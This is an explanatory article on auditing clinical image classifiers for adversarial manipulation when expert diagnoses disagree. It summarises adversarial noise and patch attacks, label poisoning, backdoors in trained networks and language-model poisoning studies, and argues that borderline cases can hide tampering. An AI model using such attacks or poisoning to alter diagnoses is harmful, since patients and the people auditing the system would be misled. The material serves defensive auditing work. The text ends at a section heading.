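# Detecting adversarial manipulation of clinical AI when ground truth is uncertain

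## Why uncertain diagnoses make manipulation hard to see

A diagnostic classifier is a program that takes in data about a patient, usually an image, and classifies a disease as present or absent. Classifiers exist for chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal photographs and magnified pictures of skin lesions. Software derives the diagnostic rules from thousands of past cases with diagnoses attached, so anyone who can change those cases, their diagnoses or the finished program can change the results doctors receive. Auditors usually look for tampering as they would for any other fault, by comparing the program's answers with the correct ones. But in much of medicine, qualified doctors disagree about the correct answer, so a deliberate error can pass for an ordinary one.

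### From labelled cases to a decision

*Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) describes two phases of a classifier, training and inference. In training, software adjusts a mathematical function until it maps a set of images to their labels, the diagnoses attached to each case, as closely as it can. In inference, the trained model predicts labels for new images.

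A diagnostic model usually outputs a number, such as a score of 0.62 for pneumonia on a chest X-ray. A threshold turns that score into a decision. This X-ray would count as pneumonia if the threshold were 0.5, but not if it were 0.7. A lower threshold catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that the choice of threshold often depends on business or clinical concerns and has little to do with technology. Someone could also tamper with the threshold, which would change diagnoses without changing any scores.

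Before release, developers test the model on labelled cases that were not used in training. Internal testing uses cases from the same collection as the training data, and external testing uses cases from elsewhere, such as another hospital. The counts below come from an invented example by Kulkarni and colleagues, in which a model is tested on 100 cases, 10 of them labelled "disease".

| | Model: healthy | Model: disease | Total |
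|---|---|---|---|
| Label: healthy | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Label: disease | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model detects, here 5 of 10, or 0.50. The false negative rate is the share of diseased patients whom the model classifies as healthy, also 0.50. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the model classifies as healthy, 80 of 90, or 0.89. Overall accuracy is 85%, even though the model misses half of the diseased patients.

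All of these numbers change when the threshold moves, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not, because it depends only on how the model ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 10 diseased and 90 healthy cases in the table make 900 such pairs. The counts show which case scored higher in only half of these pairs, so the AUROC could lie anywhere from 0.44 to 0.94, depending on the individual scores. A reported AUROC and a reported false negative rate therefore give an auditor separate evidence, and a manipulation could worsen one while barely changing the other.

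Both measures treat the labels as correct. If two of the five missed patients were healthy but mislabeled, the model missed three of eight sick patients, and its false negative rate falls from 0.50 to 0.38 with no change to the model.

### One chest X-ray, from patient to label

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a radiology report that was labelled incorrectly. The report comes from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The patient, who had a history of Hodgkin's lymphoma (a cancer of the lymphatic system) and now had a fever, was X-rayed to check for pneumonia. The radiologist found well-aerated lungs and concluded: "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." (Consolidation is the filling of air spaces in the lung, which shows up as a white patch.) The CheXpert labeller,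 a program that searches report text for diseases, picked up the word "pneumonia", mishandled the negation, and marked the X-ray as positive.

Everyday usage tends to confuse the ground truth, the reference standard and the label. The ground truth is the patient's actual condition, in this case whether there was an infection in the lungs that day. The radiologist's opinion is good evidence about it, but a single film holds limited information, and the ground truth may never be known with certainty. The reference standard is the best available procedure for assigning a diagnosis, such as a panel of radiologists or a later CT scan, and is used in place of the ground truth. The label is the entry in the dataset, which in this case was "pneumonia".

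*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024), a reporting guideline, asks researchers to write "reference standard" instead of "ground truth". The older term suggests that someone knows the absolute truth, when the label may be uncertain. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, still lists "ground truth" as a synonym for "reference standard" in its educational glossary of AI terms. An auditor who finds "ground truth" in a developer's documents should find out which procedure produced the labels.

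Label noise is any label that differs from the ground truth, whether or not anyone intended the error. If the lymphoma patient's lungs were clear, as the radiologist thought, the "pneumonia" label is noise. Label poisoning is the deliberate changing of training labels without altering the images. If an employee had entered the same "pneumonia" label to spoil the training data, it would be poisoning, but the entry in the dataset would be identical.

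Much of the noise arises between the image and the label, and it especially affects doubtful findings. Radiologists tend to report what matters for the question they were asked and, as Kulkarni and colleagues note, are likely to leave out borderline findings. They do sometimes record a doubt ("cannot exclude effusion"), but Rafferty and Rajan found no consensus on how labelling software should handle it. The CheXpert dataset has a separate category for uncertainty, while ChestX-ray14, another large public dataset, often reduces it to yes or no.

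The way diagnostic labels are produced can change how well a model appears to perform. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists labeled 650 chest X-ray studies in two ways, once from the image without any patient history and once from the written report without the image. The same models scored and ranked differently under the two sets of labels, and for some diseases the best model under one set failed under the other, even though nobody had tampered with anything. An auditor who finds that a model does worse than its developer reported must therefore first check whether they both used the same kind of label.

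### When the experts disagree

Inter-rater disagreement, where qualified readers give different diagnoses for the same case, is harder to resolve than a misread negation, which anyone can correct by opening the report. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, trace this disagreement to two sources. Annotation uncertainty comes from the labelling process, where readers slip, lack experience or struggle with the software. More readers or better training can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty comes from the image, which may not contain enough information to tell one condition from another, and adding readers generally won't resolve it. The two are difficult to tell apart in practice because both appear only as disagreement between readers.

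Most dataset developers then discard the evidence by storing a single label, taken from a majority vote or one reader's opinion. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, objects that this erases the fact that a case was borderline, meaning that qualified readers often disagree on it. The model's output loses information in the same way. Gitau describes a bone marrow cell that a model rates 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be a precursor B-cell, and that the system reports simply as a plasma cell. A model with 94% test accuracy against such labels agrees with a particular consensus 94% of the time, but it may match clinical reality at a different rate.

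Models that have not been manipulated also tend to make errors on borderline cases. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) showed six dermatologists skin images that all of their neural networks had misclassified. The dermatologists' agreement with the labels was barely better than chance on these images, but fairly good on a control group. Poor image quality explained part of this. An auditor should therefore expect a cluster of wrong answers on difficult images even without manipulation, which makes manipulation that causes such errors hard to detect.

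### The argument from borderline cases

Adversarial manipulation is a deliberate change to a model, or to its inputs, labels or training data, made to alter its diagnoses. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2019) gives the basic reason why it may be harder to spot in medicine than in other uses of image recognition. Specialists disagree about medical images even on well-defined tasks, while nobody seriously disputes whether a photograph shows a cat or a bus. Someone who submits images to a model can choose to alter only those whose true diagnosis is hard to establish. An expert who later reviews the model's diagnoses then has no firm basis for calling any of them wrong. The paper adds that a classifier is likely to be most useful in these same cases. A hospital that kept them away from the model would therefore lose much of the benefit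 of having one.

Some manipulation is easy to see when the diagnosis is clear. If someone adds invisible noise to a film of a large collapsed lung and the model reports a normal chest, any radiologist who looks at the film will see that the report is plainly wrong. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) points out that experts may easily catch such attacks because the output no longer matches what the image shows. This protection works only if someone looks at the image. The FDA's glossary gives as an example of autonomous AI a product that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports with no radiologist involved. The protection also fails if the attacker changes the visible anatomy, by painting a tumour in or out, because the image then supports the false diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues tested five radiologists on mammograms altered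 in this way, and they recognised between 29% and 71% of them as fakes.

Doubtful bone marrow cells like Gitau's can determine whether a patient meets one criterion for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The criterion is that abnormal plasma cells of a single lineage make up at least 10% of the marrow. In a sample of 500 cells, an untouched model might count 48 of these, or 9.6%. If an attacker makes the model count two more doubtful cells as abnormal, the total reaches 50 and the patient meets the criterion. A haematologist who reviews those two cells would find no sign of manipulation, because a colleague could reasonably have classified each one either way.

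Finlayson and colleagues describe financial motives for manipulation. If an insurer pays for skin surgery only when a classifier confirms the need for it, a dishonest dermatologist could add noise to images of borderline lesions so that the model always recommends the operation. The researchers judge this "nearly impossible to detect by human review". Insurers could also have a motive to manipulate images. An insurer obliged to cover eye surgery for every patient whom a model diagnoses with diabetic eye disease could alter mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations.

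Finlayson and colleagues argue this point but did not measure it. They fooled classifiers for eye, chest and skin images, but they did not show reviewers altered borderline images and count how many passed. Their claim is also strongest when a reviewer judges each case separately. If all of a dermatologist's doubtful lesions come back as "operate", an auditor can examine the imbalance across cases, even if each result is defensible. How large the imbalance must be to suggest manipulation depends on how much experts disagree.

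### Error and intent

An auditor therefore has two questions to answer, and needs to keep them apart: is the output wrong, and did someone make it so?

Errors and manipulation can occur independently. The lymphoma patient's label was very probably wrong, but the cause was a clumsy program. A dermatologist, on the other hand, might doctor the image of a lesion that later turns out to be malignant, in which case the model's answer was right even though the image had been manipulated. A later note, Finlayson (2019), *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, makes the same distinction, following other researchers who call an example adversarial if an adversary supplied it, whatever it looks like. By that definition, a doctor who takes several genuine films of one patient and submits the one most likely to get the desired answer is mounting an attack. This case is at the very edge of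 the definition because there are no altered pixels to detect.

Showing that an output is wrong also takes different evidence from showing that someone tampered with it. To show that an output is wrong, the auditor needs something better than the disputed label, such as a biopsy or a later scan. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend using such follow-up tests to correct labels wherever they exist. They exist mostly for patients whom somebody suspected of being ill, since a positive X-ray often justifies the biopsy. A patient whom a manipulated model has cleared may never have one, so false negatives are the hardest errors to confirm. Evidence of tampering need not involve the diagnosis. If a scanner stores a digital fingerprint of each image as it takes it, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest, a mismatch shows that the file has changed, though not who changed it or why, even when doctors disagree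 about what the image shows.

In a borderline case, then, the auditor may be able to learn whether someone interfered, even though they may never learn whether the output was wrong. It is at least as easy to make the opposite mistake and read intent into every error. Finlayson wrote in 2019 that adversarial attacks were nowhere close to the biggest concern in medical machine learning, and that attacks on imaging systems were still hypothetical. Distribution shift ranked high among Finlayson's concerns. It occurs when an innocent change in patients, scanners or practice makes new data differ from the training data, and it also produces wrong answers that nobody intended.

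The auditor therefore starts by listing who could alter the system, where and why, then measures how much the experts disagree and works out how much manipulation that disagreement could hide. Next, the auditor checks the training labels and images, then checks incoming cases and monitors the model in use. The auditor can use these results to decide between manipulation, honest disagreement and ordinary change, and to show a regulator that the testing would have revealed an attack if there had been one.

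## List who could alter the system, where and why

A threat model is a written list of the people who could interfere with a system, where they could do it, what they would gain and what evidence they would leave. An auditor needs one for each use of a classifier, because the same program offers different opportunities to interfere in a research project and in an insurer's claims office. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. A vendor built it on a general image model from a public website and retrains it every year on X-rays and reports from its customers. The hospital uses the model's results to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, and also sends the results to insurers to support claims for payment.

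### Following an X-ray through the system

An altered input is a case that someone changes before the model reads it, so that the model gives a wrong answer or one that person chose. The radiographers who take the X-ray are the first people who could do this. They could send whichever of several films suits their purpose, or send another patient's film. The image then goes to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), where administrators, IT staff and the manufacturer's service engineers may be able to change the stored file.

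A digital fingerprint made when an image is captured would expose later changes to the file. But Finlayson and colleagues note that an ophthalmologist could fix a specially designed patch to the camera lens, so that the image is already manipulated when it is fingerprinted. They also suggest comparing each new image with the patient's earlier ones, since X-rays and retinal photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. This would catch a swapped image but not added noise, which leaves the anatomy unchanged.

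At the labelling stage, annotators or a text-searching program turn reports into labels. The annotators, the program's maintainers and the research staff who assemble the dataset could all poison the labels. An auditor can compare each label with its report and check the log of edits. If the report is doubtful, the auditor has to rely mostly on the log.

The people who train the model can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. *BadNets* (2017) showed in two experiments that a network with a backdoor can pass tests on images without the trigger. In the first, the researchers took images from a training set of handwritten digits and added copies marked with the trigger and falsely labelled. The resulting networks misread marked digits as intended, while their error rate on unmarked digits rose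 by at most 0.17 percentage points. In the second, networks classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs.

*BadNets* considers a customer who pays someone else to train a model and one who downloads a finished model and adapts it. The hypothetical hospital faces both risks, because its vendor could plant a backdoor or could unknowingly have started from a model that already contained one. Accuracy tests would not rule out either, so the auditor needs records of where the base model came from and who handled it.

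Every update gives people outside the vendor another chance to influence training. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among those who add to training data in their ordinary work. The attacker in the paper's threat model has no access to the model's code or the training computers, and knows only roughly what kind of model is in use.

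Abtahi and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack that needs no computer access. Someone recruits 200 to 500 people to book appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms, which AI note-taking software then copies into the medical records. The researchers estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000, but have low confidence in the scenario and know of no precedent. This attack poses little threat to a pneumothorax model, since an actor can't easily fake a collapsed lung on an X-ray.

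Once the model is in use, anyone who can install software on the hospital's server could replace the model or change its threshold. If the vendor publishes a fingerprint of the approved file, the hospital can easily detect a replacement by comparing fingerprints. This check will not catch tampering that happened before the vendor released the file, because the fingerprints will match. A changed threshold should appear in the configuration log and cause a sudden shift in the share of positive results.

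### Finlayson's experiments and what followed

Finlayson and colleagues ran the best-known demonstration of altered inputs in medicine on three classifiers, which detected diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral, pneumothorax and melanoma. They built each classifier by taking ResNet-50, a standard network pretrained on everyday photographs, and training it further on public medical images. On unaltered test images, the AUROCs were 0.910, 0.937 and 0.858 respectively, roughly in line with leading systems of the time.

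They then altered the test images in two ways, with noise too faint for people to see and with a conspicuous patch. In some tests, the attacker had the model itself. In others, the attacker had only a separately trained model with the same architecture and hoped that images that fooled it would also fool the target model. As a control, the researchers pasted in patches from real medical images. The percentages below are the classifiers' accuracy.

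| Test images | Eye disease | Pneumothorax | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint noise, attacker has the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint noise, attacker has a similar model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Designed patch, attacker has the model | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Designed patch, attacker has a similar model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

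Keeping the model secret therefore gave only partial protection against noise, and almost none against the designed patch. The models' confidence gave little warning. When the attacker used a similar model to design the noise, average confidence was 91% to 93%, compared with 90% to 96% on unaltered images. Accuracy can also mislead. In the pneumothorax control, it stayed at 92.1% while the AUROC fell to 0.539, barely better than chance. This can happen when most films in a test set are normal and the model classifies nearly all of them as normal.

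These experiments, first released in 2018, showed that such attacks were technically possible under favourable conditions. The attacker could edit the digital image or cover part of it, and even the "similar" model shared the target's architecture. Finlayson and colleagues considered a shared architecture realistic because most medical imaging systems then used a small family of standard networks.

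Later work covered more models and more kinds of forgery. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues tested seven networks on four medical image collections, using seven attack methods at five strengths. Measures of how much an image had changed agreed closely with one another but had little relation to whether the attack worked, so an auditor can't assume that a nearly unchanged image is harmless. Other researchers, including Zhou and colleagues in their work on mammograms, altered the anatomy shown in images instead of adding noise.

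By 2026, someone with a false injury claim could produce a convincing X-ray of a fracture without a real patient or access to a scanner or image archive. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* describes a test in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by ChatGPT or by RoentGen, an image generator from Stanford. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed the fakes before anyone told them to look. Once they knew, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average. Years of experience made no difference, according to SciTechDaily's *Even Doctors Can’t Tell These AI X-Rays Are Fake*. The test did not measure whether a diagnostic classifier would misread the fakes.

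### How many poisoned samples an attacker needs

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model regardless of dataset size, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. If they are right, a hospital can't protect a model by diluting bad data with millions of good cases. The primary studies support the claim well for some language models but much less well for diagnostic imaging.

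The main evidence for "whatever the size" comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of four sizes on general text, adding a small number of documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

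The lower figure comes from *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which showed that as few as 100 examples could make language models treat a chosen phrase as negative across many tasks. Those tasks were also general, such as classifying and summarising text.

Abtahi and colleagues cite *BadNets* for the claim that attacking an imaging network takes about 200 to 400 poisoned images, whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million. But *BadNets* used digits and traffic signs, and none of its datasets came near a million images. It reports success when backdoored images were 10% of the training set, which would be about 6,000 images in the standard collection of 60,000 digits.

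Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), whom the review also cites, did argue in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that percentages are a poor measure of an attacker's budget, but their own results were far less alarming. They put 500 poisoned images into CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small everyday photographs, and trained networks on it from scratch. Six attack methods succeeded in 0.67% to 26% of trials. However, those attacks had to keep the images looking natural and correctly labelled, and an insider who can also change labels has an easier task.

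None of these four studies used medical data. Yet the review's summary table lists results from general language models under "clinical documentation and diagnosis", and its imaging row mentions "some medical imaging datasets" without naming them. An auditor of a chest X-ray model can reasonably plan for an attacker with a few hundred images, but 100 to 500 is not a measured threshold for such models.

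In one of the review's hypothetical cases, an insider slips about 250 poisoned images into a training set of a million. A hospital network's model then misses early lung cancers in particular groups of patients, and nobody notices for years. Abtahi and colleagues describe their scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents", and base their estimates of how long detection would take on expert judgement.

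The scenario is still useful for deciding where to look. The 250 images are 0.025% of the full dataset. If they all came from one of 50 hospitals that each contributed 20,000 images, they would be 1.25% of that hospital's images, so checking each hospital separately is much more likely to find them than checking the full dataset at once.

The share of a class that is poisoned also depends on the class's original size. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which tested detection methods on chest X-rays among other images, gives a formula for that share. If poisoned images make up a fraction *p* of the dataset, and the class they join originally made up a fraction *q*, they make up *p*/(*q* + *p*) of that class. If half of the million images are labelled "healthy" and an attacker adds the 250 images to that class, they make up only 0.05% of it.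 In a disease class that originally held 1% of the dataset, the same images would make up 2.4%. An attacker who wants the model to miss disease would use the "healthy" label, where the poison is most diluted.

### Manipulated billing codes

Hospitals record diagnoses and procedures as standard codes, and insurers pay according to those codes. Choosing the codes that pay most is called upcoding. Finlayson and colleagues cite a finding that some physicians routinely billed at the highest allowable level more than 90% of the time. A follow-up article, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), shifted the emphasis from images to insurance claims. By then, according to the *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, insurers were using machine learning to make first decisions on claims, and providers were finding by trial and error which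 combinations of codes were accepted.

False codes can also affect a diagnostic model if its developer uses them as labels or to confirm a diagnosis. A doctor who codes a doubtful film as pneumothorax to earn a higher payment may never have heard of the model. Although the false code was deliberate, the resulting wrong label is label noise, not poisoning, because nobody meant to alter the model's diagnoses.

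*The Ontological Attack Surface*, a July 2026 preprint, argues that an attacker could exploit the everyday ways in which coded records drift from clinical reality. Its evidence for an attack is a simulation of 1,000 synthetic patients over 100 rounds. Total error reached 2.94 when a small distortion persisted and fed back into later records, compared with 0.39 for a single large injection of false data and 0.31 for accidental drift. The earlier report on that simulation, *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop*, found that coordinated interference with both documentation and coding caused 1.55 times as much error as interference at one point.

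The preprint then looked for similar distortions in real records from 275 hospital admissions. In these records, 31.2% of code assignments were "unspecified", and 25.8% false positives remained under every scoring method. Real records therefore have these weaknesses, but the attacker was present only in the simulation. *Adversarial Ontology* (2026), a companion paper, covers only administrative software in primary care, so the results apply to a hospital X-ray model only by analogy.

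Auditors should follow codes over time, because a slow distortion may look harmless in any single month. The July preprint suggests that summary statistics are enough for this, which would help where privacy law makes it hard to inspect individual records. Software can also compare codes with doctors' notes, as *The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing With Artificial Intelligence* describes for fraud detection.

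### Who would gain

In many clinical uses, nobody has much reason to cheat. The *FAQ* suggests asking whether the people who supply the data want a different answer from the people who run the algorithm, and accepts that in many settings they don't. For example, a hospital that uses a model to decide which films to read first wants its own films read correctly. Finlayson also doubted that many people would attack diagnostic software just to hurt patients, since hackers have known how to attack pacemakers for over a decade and few seem to have wanted to.

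Finlayson was also sceptical about fraud with altered images. In 2019 Finlayson found no insurer or regulator that used image-reading software to approve anything, and expected legal and moral scruples to stop most doctors from submitting an outright fake. Many would be more comfortable with a subtler change, such as rotating an image slightly.

The opposing argument is based on fraud that already happens. Finlayson and colleagues cite a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations, and they build on this case in their example of a dermatologist who fools an insurer's classifier. *The Threat of Adversarial Attack*, a study of COVID-19 CT scans, also names insurance fraud as a motive for making healthy scans look infected.

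Drug trials could offer much larger rewards. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that the median cancer drug had earned $1.67 billion within about four years of approval. Trials often use tumour size on CT scans as a secondary measure of whether a drug works. If regulators let software measure the tumours, the company running a trial could profit by making small changes to many scans. Finlayson and colleagues were predicting how regulators might act, and they gave no example of a company altering scans this way.

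Abtahi and colleagues add sabotage, rivalry between health systems and hostility towards particular groups of patients as motives, but give no evidence of how common they are. Financial gain is better documented, and whether anyone has that motive depends on what the model's output is used for. In the invented hospital, almost nobody has a reason to tamper with output used for the reading queue, but some people do when it is used for insurance claims. The auditor should therefore revise the threat model whenever the hospital finds a new use for the output, even if the software stays the same.

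### What has been confirmed

Regulators and news outlets have confirmed security flaws and data misuse in radiology, but these fall short of tampering with a diagnosis. In March 2026, the FDA classified a correction to a GE HealthCare image viewer as a Class II recall (Iversen, 2026, *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*). The viewer displays mammograms and other images, and the flaw could expose users' login details. GE HealthCare also recalled 24 CT systems in the US over a weakness in how a connected server verifies users' identities (Iversen, 2026, *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability*). A stolen login would complicate an audit because the access log would record the wrong person.

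In November 2026, Stempniak reported in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that Weill Cornell Medicine in New York had confirmed improper use of patient information in radiology AI research. The case involved people with access to data, not a software flaw, and they misused the data rather than changing it.

The small number of confirmed tampering cases is only weak reassurance, because a hospital that keeps no digital fingerprints of its images or models could miss an attack on borderline films and so have nothing to report.

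### A threat table for the chest X-ray model

The table applies this to the invented hospital. The priorities are judgements for this use only. They are highest where many people have routine access and money depends on the result. A vendor's backdoor ranks lower because few people could plant one, although it could affect every customer at once.

| Stage | Who has access | What they could change | What they could gain | Trace to look for | Priority |
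|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Radiographers, service engineers | Choose a favourable film, swap patients, place an object in view | Payment for a procedure | Repeat exposures in the scanner log; mismatch with the patient's earlier films | High |
| Archive | PACS administrators, IT staff, an intruder with a stolen login | Alter or replace the stored image | Payment, or evidence for a lawsuit | Fingerprint differs from the one made at capture; unusual access | High |
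| Labelling | Annotators, maintainers of the labelling program, research staff | Relabel pneumothorax as healthy, perhaps in one patient group | Sabotage, or harm to a competitor | Edit log; label contradicts the report | Medium |
| Training | Vendor's engineers, contractors, supplier of the base model | Plant a backdoor | A chosen result whenever the trigger is present | Gaps in the records of data and base model; clean accuracy may look normal | Medium |
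| Yearly update | Staff at any contributing hospital | Add a few hundred poisoned films | Sabotage, or a later false result | One contributor's films look unusual; old and new versions disagree on the same films | Medium |
| Deployment | Hospital IT staff, vendor's support staff | Substitute the model or move the threshold | More or fewer positive results, and so payments | Model fingerprint differs from the approved one; configuration log; jump in positives | Medium |
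| Billing | Doctors, coding staff | Enter a code that pays more | Higher payment | Code contradicts the report; slow drift in the mix of codes | High |

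## Measure how much the experts disagree

Suppose a model and a radiologist give different answers on 15% of chest X-rays. The model needs investigating if two radiologists would differ on only 5% of the same films, but the 15% figure alone is no reason for suspicion if they would differ on 20%. An auditor therefore has to establish the normal rate of disagreement for the same disease, kind of patient and kind of label before looking for anything abnormal. The auditor also needs to know the causes of disagreement, because blurred images, cautious readers and a faulty labelling program can all produce the same rate.

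### Separate the causes

Some images contain too little information to settle the diagnosis. Stutz and colleagues reviewed the least certain cases in a skin-image dataset with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a little to annotators' mistakes. The review was informal, but it suggests that most of the disagreement would have remained even with more careful labelling. Better photographs might have removed some of it. The dermatologists who worked with Cino and colleagues struggled with 18 of 270 images because the images were blurred or otherwise of low quality.

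Readers can also see the same thing but apply different thresholds. One radiologist reports a faint line at the edge of the lung as a pneumothorax, while another wants clearer evidence. When they disagree, the first will mostly be the one calling the film positive. Careless errors go in both directions and also turn up on easy films. To tell these causes apart, an auditor can put some films back into each reader's queue a few weeks later. A reader who slipped will usually correct the answer, while a reader with a low threshold will usually repeat it. On an ambiguous film, the second answer could go either way.

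Labelling programs also introduce label noise when they turn a hedge such as "probable" into a plain yes or no. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Expert Uncertainty Guided Generalized Label Smoothing for Medical Noisy Label Learning*, argue that this noise is systematic because it is concentrated in the films that radiologists were unsure about. They propose a seven-point scale instead, from −3 (definitely absent) to 3 (definitely present), with 0 for complete ambiguity.

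To build such a scale, someone must decide how much doubt each phrase expresses. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) ranked hedging phrases by having four language models make a total of 8,610 pairwise comparisons. An auditor could use a ranking like this to check whether a labelling program treats strong and weak hedges alike. However, a hedge records one radiologist's doubt rather than disagreement between radiologists, since two who both write "possible pneumonia" agree with each other.

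The extraction program adds errors of its own, like the misread negation in the lymphoma patient's report. The auditor can measure these errors by having people label a sample of reports and comparing their labels with the program's. The auditor should not count these errors as disagreement between doctors, because that would make the baseline too high, and a model could look normal when it isn't.

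### Calculate kappa, but keep the table

Two readers who both call most films negative will agree often even if neither looks at the films. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most agreement beyond chance that the readers could have reached:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this invented example, two radiologists read the same 100 films.

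| | Reader B: positive | Reader B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: positive | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Reader A: negative | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 films, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each calls 30% of films positive. By chance alone, both would say "positive" on 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of films and "negative" on 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%, so expected agreement is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

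Kappa doesn't show why readers disagree. If reader A had said "positive" on all 20 disputed films, kappa would be 0.55, almost the same. But the cause would now clearly be a difference in thresholds, which the two readers might fix by talking. Kappa also depends on how common the disease is. If the readers agreed on 5 positive and 75 negative films and split the other 20 evenly, they would still agree 80% of the time, but kappa would fall to 0.22. If an auditor finds different kappas at a screening clinic and an emergency department, the difference may come from how common the disease is among their patients.

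You also can't tell from kappa how often either reader is wrong. In the table above, reader A might be right about every film, in which case B missed 10 of 30 diseased patients. B might equally be right about every film. Or both might have missed the same 15 small pneumothoraces among the 60 films they agreed were negative. Kappa is 0.52 in all three cases. The error rates can't be calculated from the table because there are five unknowns (the share of patients with the disease, and each reader's sensitivity and specificity) but only three independent numbers in the table once the total is fixed.

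### Disagreement in radiology, dermatology and pathology

Disagreement between readers on chest X-rays depends heavily on the finding. Kulkarni and colleagues cite a study in which kappa ranged from 0.24 to 0.63 across abnormalities. A single kappa for all chest X-ray findings is therefore of little use to someone auditing a pneumothorax model.

Disagreement also varies from one X-ray to the next. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 500 X-rays from CheXpert that five radiologists had each read independently for nine findings. They took the majority answer as the reference standard and compared three other radiologists with it. These three matched the majority 95% of the time when all five had agreed, but only 63% of the time when the five had split three to two. A coin toss would have matched it 50% of the time.

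*Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024) started from 2,500 cases in a Stanford system for online consultations. Three board-certified dermatologists independently ranked the possible diagnoses for each case, using up to six photographs and a structured medical history. Software then mapped their answers to 419 conditions. The three dermatologists each put a different condition first in 40.7% of cases photographed in the clinic and 35.3% of cases photographed by patients themselves.

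The raw counts for the clinic cases, 284 of 1,311, come to only about 22%. The published figure of 40.7% is probably higher because the researchers kept only a fifth of the eczema cases and half of some other common ones, then weighted their results to restore the usual mix. If so, the dermatologists disagreed most about these common conditions, and the 40.7% applies to a clinic with Stanford's mix of patients.

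Grouping answers into fewer categories reduces disagreement but doesn't remove it. When Stutz and colleagues sorted 419 skin conditions into low, medium and high risk, certainty rose on average, but many cases still had support for more than one risk level. An auditor therefore can't assume that doctors who disagree on the diagnosis will agree on how urgent it is.

The six dermatologists in the study by Cino and colleagues, each with more than 20 years of experience, also agreed less with one another on the 190 images that had defeated the neural networks than on the 80 control images. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two readers, was 0.456 on the control images and 0.275 on the hard ones. Cohen's kappa between the dermatologists' diagnoses and the dataset's labels fell much further, from 0.61 to 0.08. Bad labels are unlikely to be the main explanation, because microscopic examination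 of tissue had confirmed the diagnosis in 245 of the 254 difficult images whose source the researchers could trace. The dermatologists therefore seem to have agreed with one another more than with the confirmed diagnosis on the hard images, which suggests that they shared some mistakes.

Pathologists, who examine the tissue, also disagree. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which the mean kappa between pathologists was about 0.5. That is close to the invented example above, even though biopsy is usually the reference standard. A biopsy gives an auditor stronger evidence than a photograph, but when the biopsy is borderline, the auditor should ask for more than one pathologist's reading.

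### Estimate each reader's errors with Dawid-Skene

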